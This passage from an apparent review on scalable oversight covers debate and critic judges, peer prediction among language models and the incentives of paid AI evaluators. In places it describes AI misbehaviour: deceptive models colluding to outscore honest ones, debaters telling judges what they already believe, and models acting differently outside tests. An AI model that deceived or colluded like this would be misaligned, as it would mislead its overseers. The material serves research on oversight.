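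Rebuttals added almost nothing. Similarly, most of the human judges in Khan and colleagues' study said they relied on quotations. In both cases, showing the judge where to look seems to have helped more than the argument that followed.

According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, an earlier report on the same project, Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles alone but gained a great deal from a critic, while gpt-oss-20B solved 59% of the coding problems and gained nothing. The judge's own ability to solve the problems therefore doesn't explain who benefited. Two other conditions fit the results better. The critic had to be better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said instead of summarising it. When gpt-oss-20B reached a correct verdict on code without a critic, it had done some of its own checking 67%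 to 82% of the time. With a critic, the figure fell to between 16% and 31%.

These conditions come from only five pairings in the original report. The successful judges may also have been less careful than they looked, because the figures for checking cover only correct verdicts. The later results include the critic's mistakes. On one measure, the Qwen3.5-35B judge scored 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because critics go wrong on harder problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly just accepted the critic's opinion, despite instructions to check for itself.

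Such a judge appears to do well when the critic is honest, but a dishonest critic could presumably mislead it. The experiments didn't test this, since the critic was free to agree and wasn't rewarded for winning. One reader, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that the method "just sounds like a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. They plan to train players under rules that reward and penalise players when they disagree, and penalise both when they agree on a wrong answer. This would remove the prize that two liars share in Ana's game, but only on questions where someone knows the answer.

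### Peer prediction with models

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on models. Several models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, then predicts one participant's answer with and without seeing another's. The participant whose answer served as the clue earns:

log P(other answer, given the clue) − log P(other answer)

In one example, the expert's log-probability for Grace's answer falls from −309.0 to −325.4 when it is given Eve's answer, so Eve scores −16.4. In theory, honest answers form an equilibrium under this rule, and no other equilibrium gives higher scores, if everyone starts with the same beliefs about how answers are related. A large and varied group can make up for some disagreement in those beliefs.

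The rule improves on the one that let Ana and Ben gain by calling all work "sound". With the same abilities and odds as before, honesty earns each of them about 0.013 points per report. If both always say "sound" and the expert expects it, neither report helps to predict the other, so they earn nothing. But an expert that still assumed they were honest would give them ln(0.784 / 0.74) ≈ 0.058 points, about four times as much as honesty earns. If both always reported the opposite of what they saw, each report would predict the other as well as before, so once the expert had adapted, they would earn exactly as much as by telling the truth.

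Qiu and colleagues also tested whether the scores could repair a dishonest model. They first trained an eight-billion-parameter model on deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy from 50.8% to 34.2%. They then had four copies of a model answer questions, one of which was told to deceive, and trained the dishonest model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. This raised its accuracy to 43.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss. The expert had only 135 million parameters, yet its scores worked better for this purpose than direct grades from a model 50 times its size.

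Small experts were also good at separating honest from deceptive participants. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the deceivers were 5 to 20 times the size of the grader, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap exceeded 100 times. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the clue, so a misleading clue does more damage and gets a lower score. The method worked much better in mathematics, where scores had a correlation of 0.80 with accuracy across topics, than in the humanities, where the correlation was 0.02.

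Qiu's results look much better than those of Gao and colleagues, whose human players settled on uninformative reports. But Qiu's models answered as instructed and the researchers scored the answers afterwards, so the models, unlike Gao's players, had no chance to discover that they could gain by lying together.

Qiu and colleagues found the same weakness when they varied the number of deceivers. In one test with four participants, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but when two or three participants were deceptive, the deceivers scored better. The theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers one player deviating while the rest are honest. The human experiment is therefore still a warning for developers who would train many copies of the same model on these scores, because the copies are likely to change in the same direction.

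### Which human results apply

Findings about human judges carry over best, because the judge may still be human when the players are not. In the COVID-19 debates, honesty was a losing strategy before judges strongly convinced of the wrong answer. Carro and colleagues' models switched sides when they learned a judge was likely to disagree with them. These results suggest that a model rewarded for winning would learn to tell such judges what they already believe, if it could identify them.

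According to the safety-case sketch, random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, so a judge who is occasionally tired is less of a danger than one who is always wrong about the same thing. In the sketch, a model that imitates human judges decides the debates. It wouldn't tire, but it would copy their shared biases and could add some of its own. Developers would then have to measure both the errors in human judgments and how much the model's judgments differ from human ones.

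Weaknesses that people find in the rules generally carry over to AI players too. If people find a lie that wins, an AI player can also use it, but if they find none, a model with more practice still might. Turn-taking is a simple example of an exploitable rule. Carro and colleagues found that when debaters took turns, the AI judge clearly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models. Any player that could choose when to speak would gain from this without a better argument. Simultaneous speeches remove the advantage. Some rules, such as cross-examination, are awkward only for people, so those problems don't carry over.

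The honest win rate among humans is harder to apply to AI players. Better liars would lower it and better honest debaters would raise it. In debates about stories with checkable quotations, the second effect seems to have been larger, but there is no reason to expect this where the honest side can't find the flaw in the other side's argument. The human figure comes from one set of players, judges and questions, so it is best measured again with the models a developer intends to use.

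A developer can infer almost nothing about a model from how often people choose honesty. Gneezy's senders often told the truth when lying would have earned them more, because they had scruples that training may not reproduce in a model. Confusion about the rules causes much of the misreporting in auctions and matching, but whether a model would be confused too depends on how it chooses its strategy. A model that has learned from rewards doesn't need to understand why a strategy works, while one that reads the rules and reasons about them could misunderstand them much as a person does.

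Developers can measure a model's choices directly by telling it how often the honest side wins and letting it pick a side, as in the experiment proposed for people. They could run thousands of such trials cheaply. But the result would hold only for that model at that stage of its training, and only if the model behaved the same way in situations that didn't look like tests.

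## Do the findings carry over to people paid to evaluate AI?

AI companies pay people to rate answers, compare outputs and look for failures. These evaluators are players too, since they can work carefully, guess, defer to the system or hand the task to another AI. The findings on human judges partly carry over to them. People who check an AI's answer often become more convinced of it even when it is wrong, and the few tests of bonuses haven't shown that money makes people more careful. But experimenters have hardly tested the incentives that probably matter most to working evaluators, such as the risk of losing a contract.

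### What a shortcut costs

Suppose a rater earns $1 per item. Her employer checks 5% of the items and deducts $5 for a wrong answer on a checked item. If she guesses and is wrong half the time, her expected penalty per item is:

0.05 × 0.5 × $5 = $0.125

If careful work always gives the right answer, she does better by guessing whenever that work costs her more than 12.5 cents, or about 37 seconds of her time at $12 an hour.

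The rater has a better shortcut than guessing, which is to ask another AI. Suppose a careful check takes two minutes of her time, worth 40 cents. The system she is rating gives the right answer 75% of the time, so if she approves everything, she is wrong on a quarter of the items. Another AI would judge 90% of the items correctly, and the copying and pasting would take 5 cents' worth of her time.

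| Strategy | Cost of her time | Expected penalty | Average gain per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work carefully | 40 cents | 0 | 60 cents |
| Guess | 0 | 12.5 cents | 87.5 cents |
| Defer to the system | 0 | 6.25 cents | 93.75 cents |
| Use another AI | 5 cents | 2.5 cents | 92.5 cents |

Raising her pay to $2 would add a dollar to every row without changing which strategy is best. The penalty would have to exceed $32 for careful work to pay better than deferring, and $70 for it to pay better than using the other AI.

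The employer could instead check only items that the system got wrong. A rater who always deferred would then fail every check, so a penalty above $8 would make careful work pay better than deferring. She could still guess, and stopping that would take a penalty above $16.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

*Confirmation bias*, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, began by re-examining a successful 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues. In that experiment, people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The team thought strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped.

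The transcripts suggest a simpler explanation for the factual questions. People may have answered the ones they knew and deferred to the model on the others. They sent the model an average of 4.5 messages before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they did best when they sent none. A replication with a stronger model showed the same pattern. This doesn't prove the explanation, because people probably also ask more about questions they find hard. The pattern was absent from questions about long stories, where a five-minute limit kept people from reading the whole text, so they would seldom have known the answer.

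This strategy can beat the model without anyone catching a mistake in its reasoning. Suppose an evaluator knows the answers to 20% of the questions, and the model is right 75% of the time on every kind of question. Her accuracy is then:

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75% = 80%

If the model improves to 99%, she adds only 0.2 percentage points. She also never catches an error on a question she can't answer herself, which is where a supervisor most needs help.

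In the first new experiment, 192 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for research participants, each answered four questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They were unlikely to know the answers, but they could question a model that was right 75% of the time when asked directly. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, so they would have done better by copying the model's answers.

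Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the other half, but the planned tests showed no significant benefit. An exploratory analysis did show that the arguments helped on questions where the model's own answer was wrong.

A random half of the participants also learned that they could earn a £6 bonus, but this had no detectable effect. *Confirmation bias* explains that they would get the bonus only if an AI that imitated their way of questioning became at least ten percentage points more accurate on other questions. Nobody earned it, and the result is weak evidence about the effect of paying evaluators for being right.

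Some participants did more than defer to the model. In 72 cases, a participant reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer was wrong. The model changed its answer in 20 of these, but in 40 the participant noticed contradictions or pieced the answer together from several replies. A model that lied consistently would leave fewer contradictions to notice.

### Twenty minutes of research

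For the main experiment, the researchers hired 106 British freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers stated how likely each answer was, read GPT-4's answer, spent about 20 minutes researching online and then gave a final probability. They knew that GPT-4 was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 75% of the questions.

Half of the freelancers also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. That half answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 74% for those without suggestions. Neither group did better than the model. Poor suggestions may be part of the reason. Experts thought only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions for questions it had got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

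Researching a question made people more confident in GPT-4's answer on average, even when the answer was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. Several said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as confirmation. Ten other people did the same research without seeing an AI answer and averaged 73%. Two of the ten beat all 106 freelancers in the main experiment and two did worse than nearly all the freelancers, so the group is too small to show whether seeing the AI's answer helped or hurt.

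Paying a bonus for correct answers doesn't seem to have made much difference. The first wave of 67 freelancers earned $17.50 per question whether they were right or wrong. The 39 in the second wave could also earn $15 for each correct answer. In both waves, freelancers who saw no suggestions were right 74% of the time. This is weak evidence about bonuses, because the researchers changed the instructions at the same time and didn't assign the bonus at random.

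The bonus also paid little for research. Copying GPT-4 would have earned a freelancer an average bonus of $11.25 per question. If 20 minutes of research had raised her accuracy from 75% to 80%, her average bonus would have risen by 75 cents, or $2.25 per hour of research.

The researchers stress that their null results apply to these simple methods, not to debates with several rounds. They also know of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with advice from a leading model that picks its own answer. The human debate experiments instead compared debate with an adviser who was wrong half the time, and a judge gains nothing by deferring to such an adviser.

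People may also defer more as they gain experience with a system. In a separate experiment reported in *Safe and Effective Human-AI Systems* (Walter, 2026), people guessed the number of dots in an image with help from an algorithm. Feedback made their guesses more accurate, but it also made them follow the algorithm more closely in similar rounds.

### Handing the task to another AI

*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that 33% to 46% of workers on Mechanical Turk used a language model to summarise research abstracts. A later experiment on Prolific, reported in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), randomly varied the instructions about using a model and the obstacles to using one. With no such instructions or obstacles, an estimated 28% of summaries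 came from a model. Asking workers not to use one and showing the text as an image reduced this to 16%.

Workers' own reports of whether they had used AI were unreliable. There was strong evidence that 31 workers had used a language model, such as text pasted along with parts of ChatGPT's interface, but only 11 of them admitted it. The AI summaries also kept more of the important keywords than the human ones, so an employer who checked only the quality of the work would have favoured the workers who used AI.

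Newer estimates of AI use by survey participants vary widely. In mid-2025, Xu and Malkin (2026, *A Penny for Your Prompts*) ran a short survey about drones and flagged people who repeatedly copied questions and pasted in answers, or who admitted using AI. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific (four people) and 84% on Mechanical Turk. They flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use AI, but the difference between four people and none could be chance.

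In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions, so they didn't have to guess from pasted text. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but it had contributed to only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the AI-assisted submissions.

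The workers risked almost no loss of pay by using ChatGPT. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the submissions made with its help and 99.7% of the others. They also paid for all 60 submissions in which the worker had used it despite an explicit ban. If only penalties mattered, the workers in this sample should have used AI far more often than they did. Some may have disliked breaking the rules, as Gneezy's senders disliked lying. Others may have found it quicker to answer a short question themselves. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took about ten minutes to complete the survey, compared with about six for the others, though this difference wasn't statistically significant.

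The 1% figure probably can't be applied to professional raters. Sehgal and colleagues found that AI help was more common in longer and better-paid studies, and evaluation work is often both. Their sample included only people who used ChatGPT weekly and agreed to share their histories. About three quarters of them also used other AI services, which the study didn't cover.

Evidence about professional raters is mostly anecdotal. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported that several contractors had lost their work for using AI to do it. According to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, which summarises his reporting, one contractor said that colleagues used AI all the time and that many had been caught. Another, who had trained models for several firms, admitted choosing answers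 at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Saving effort can explain the random choices, but not deliberately picking the worst answer, because that requires reading the answers.

### Hidden tests and other defences

Employers usually check raters with hidden test items, which are questions with known answers mixed into the work. For example, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), annotators earned $12 an hour labeling quotations from interviews, and the researchers tested them on four quotations whose labels earlier annotators had overwhelmingly agreed on. Choosing such clear cases avoids punishing anyone for a reasonable disagreement, but it also makes the test easy. A rater who guesses will fail, but one who uses a language model may pass, and passing doesn't show that a rater works carefully on difficult items.

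Discarding careless workers can also be expensive. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), the researchers had to discard the work of 23 of their 41 crowdworkers but still paid them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from about $41 to $93. Local students cost about $69 per 100 labels. They were also more accurate than crowdworkers who called themselves experts in English (81% against 69%), though the student group was too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

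Blocking one shortcut may lead people to take another. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they found signs of AI use in at least 27.5% of responses, compared with 84% before. But 29% of the participants now gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies.

Some tests can still tell people from machines. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites an experiment in which 98% of Prolific participants passed a video-based attention check, compared with 17% of AI agents working alone. But such a test wouldn't stop a person who watches the video and then asks a chatbot to do the rating.

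Researchers who suspect AI use don't always act on it. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 58 of them to evaluate the output of AI models. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers, 17 rejected submissions, seven withheld payment and 13 did nothing. Doing nothing is sometimes reasonable, because punishing people on weak evidence is unfair to honest workers, but it leaves dishonest workers without a penalty. Of all 155 people who took the survey, nine said they had used AI to fill in parts of it.

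Commercial employers seem stricter. According to International Business Times Australia, the people who audit OpenAI's contractors are not allowed to use AI detectors, which their guidelines call unreliable, or to tell a contractor what made them suspicious. HuffPost Greece's *«Αιμομιξία» στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, an article based on interviews by New Scientist, describes a worker who broke the rules by using AI and was then promoted to a job catching others who did the same. His firm took screenshots of workers' computers at random times.

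### Paying people to find failures

Red-teamers are evaluators who try to make a system misbehave so that its developers can fix the problem. A flat wage gives them little reason to keep looking for failures, while a bonus for every failure encourages them to repeat a single attack that works.

Walter tested whether a reward for novelty solves this. In two online experiments, people tried to get harassing text out of a language model by chatting with it, and their scores depended on how harmful and how novel the results were. Walter describes a "backfiring effect" and discusses the skill the task required and the strategies participants chose.

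Such a reward could backfire. Suppose a familiar attack works half the time and pays $1 per success, while a new one works 10% of the time and pays $3. The familiar attack earns more on average, 50 cents per attempt against 30 cents. A red-teamer who responds to the higher reward by experimenting would find fewer failures and earn less. Paying more than $5 per new success would make the new attack more profitable, but perhaps only skilled red-teamers would find anything new.

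### Does laboratory honesty predict honesty at work?

Employers might hope to identify honest evaluators with a short game in which players can earn more by cheating. Two studies give some support for this. *Laboratory Measure of Cheating Predicts School Misconduct* (Cohn and Maréchal, 2018) found that school students who cheated in an experiment were also more likely to disrupt lessons, miss school and leave homework undone. *Cheating in the Lab Predicts Fraud in the Field* (Dai, Galeotti and Villeval, 2018) found a similar link between cheating in laboratory tasks and dodging fares on public transport.

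The second study also suggests that people's honesty changes with their circumstances. Fare dodgers who had just been fined generally cheated less in the laboratory than other fare dodgers. A person's result on an honesty test may therefore depend partly on whether they have recently been caught.

The connection looks weaker when the dishonesty is less obvious. Among medical students, misreporting in the real match with hospitals only loosely predicted misreporting in the experiment, though confusion may explain these misreports better than dishonesty. Neither cheating study followed people who evaluate AI, and someone who would never dodge a fare may not see guessing on a boring item as cheating.

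Even if cheating in the game is linked to taking shortcuts at work, the link may be too weak to use in hiring. Suppose 10% of applicants would take shortcuts at work, and 60% of those applicants cheat in the game, compared with 30% of the rest. Out of 1,000 applicants, 60 who would take shortcuts and 270 who would work carefully would cheat. Rejecting everyone who cheated would turn away more than four careful workers for each one who would take shortcuts. Records of past work may be more useful. Sehgal and colleagues recommend combining signs of poor quality from many studies to find the few workers responsible for most AI use.

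### Careers, repeated contracts and high stakes

Researchers have tested some features of real evaluation, though seldom on professional evaluators. They have offered bonuses, but those in *Confirmation bias* were either hard to earn or introduced alongside other changes. Boudreau and McCubbins varied checks and fines for the experts who gave advice, not for the jurors who judged it. Expertise has had little visible effect so far. In *Confirmation bias*, freelancers with experience in law, medicine or invented languages didn't do significantly better, but these categories were broad, and a specialist judging work in her own field might do much better.

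Long-term contracts could greatly change the incentives. Losing a job worth $1,000 in future earnings would deter the rater far more than a $5 penalty. But an employer who dismissed people after one failed check would soon lose careful raters too. If a careful rater is wrong on 5% of items and each item has a 5% chance of being checked, she has a 92% chance of failing at least one check over 1,000 items.

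A longer record makes it easier to tell careful raters from those who simply defer to the AI. With 50 checks, a rule that allows six failures would dismiss about 1% of careful raters and 98% of those who always defer to a system that is right 75% of the time. None of the experiments described here lasted long enough, or offered enough future work, to show whether people respond to a rule like this.

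Real contracts may also weaken the threat of dismissal. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* describes a project whose client sharply cut the time allowed per task and withheld pay for tasks that ran over. If the rater in the example had only one minute per item, two minutes of careful work would earn her nothing and still cost her 40 cents. Projects also end without warning, so a good record may not lead to more work.

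*The Secret Life of Data Labelers* reports that some workers keep several accounts so they can continue working if they lose one. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts, which are valuable because companies pay trainers less in poorer countries. The person doing the evaluation may therefore not be the one who passed the entrance test and built up a good record. In *Confirmation bias*, where the rules allowed substitutes, at least one freelancer passed the work on to someone else.

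The stakes are also higher for a paid evaluator. A wrong answer about Lojban has no consequences outside the experiment, but approving a dangerous AI system could contribute to serious harm, so she may take more care. But *Confirmation bias* points out that she may also begin by believing the system is safe, because it is usually right and her institution would welcome a favourable result. The people in that paper's experiment had no employer hoping for a particular answer, and doing research still tended to strengthen their trust in the AI when it was wrong.
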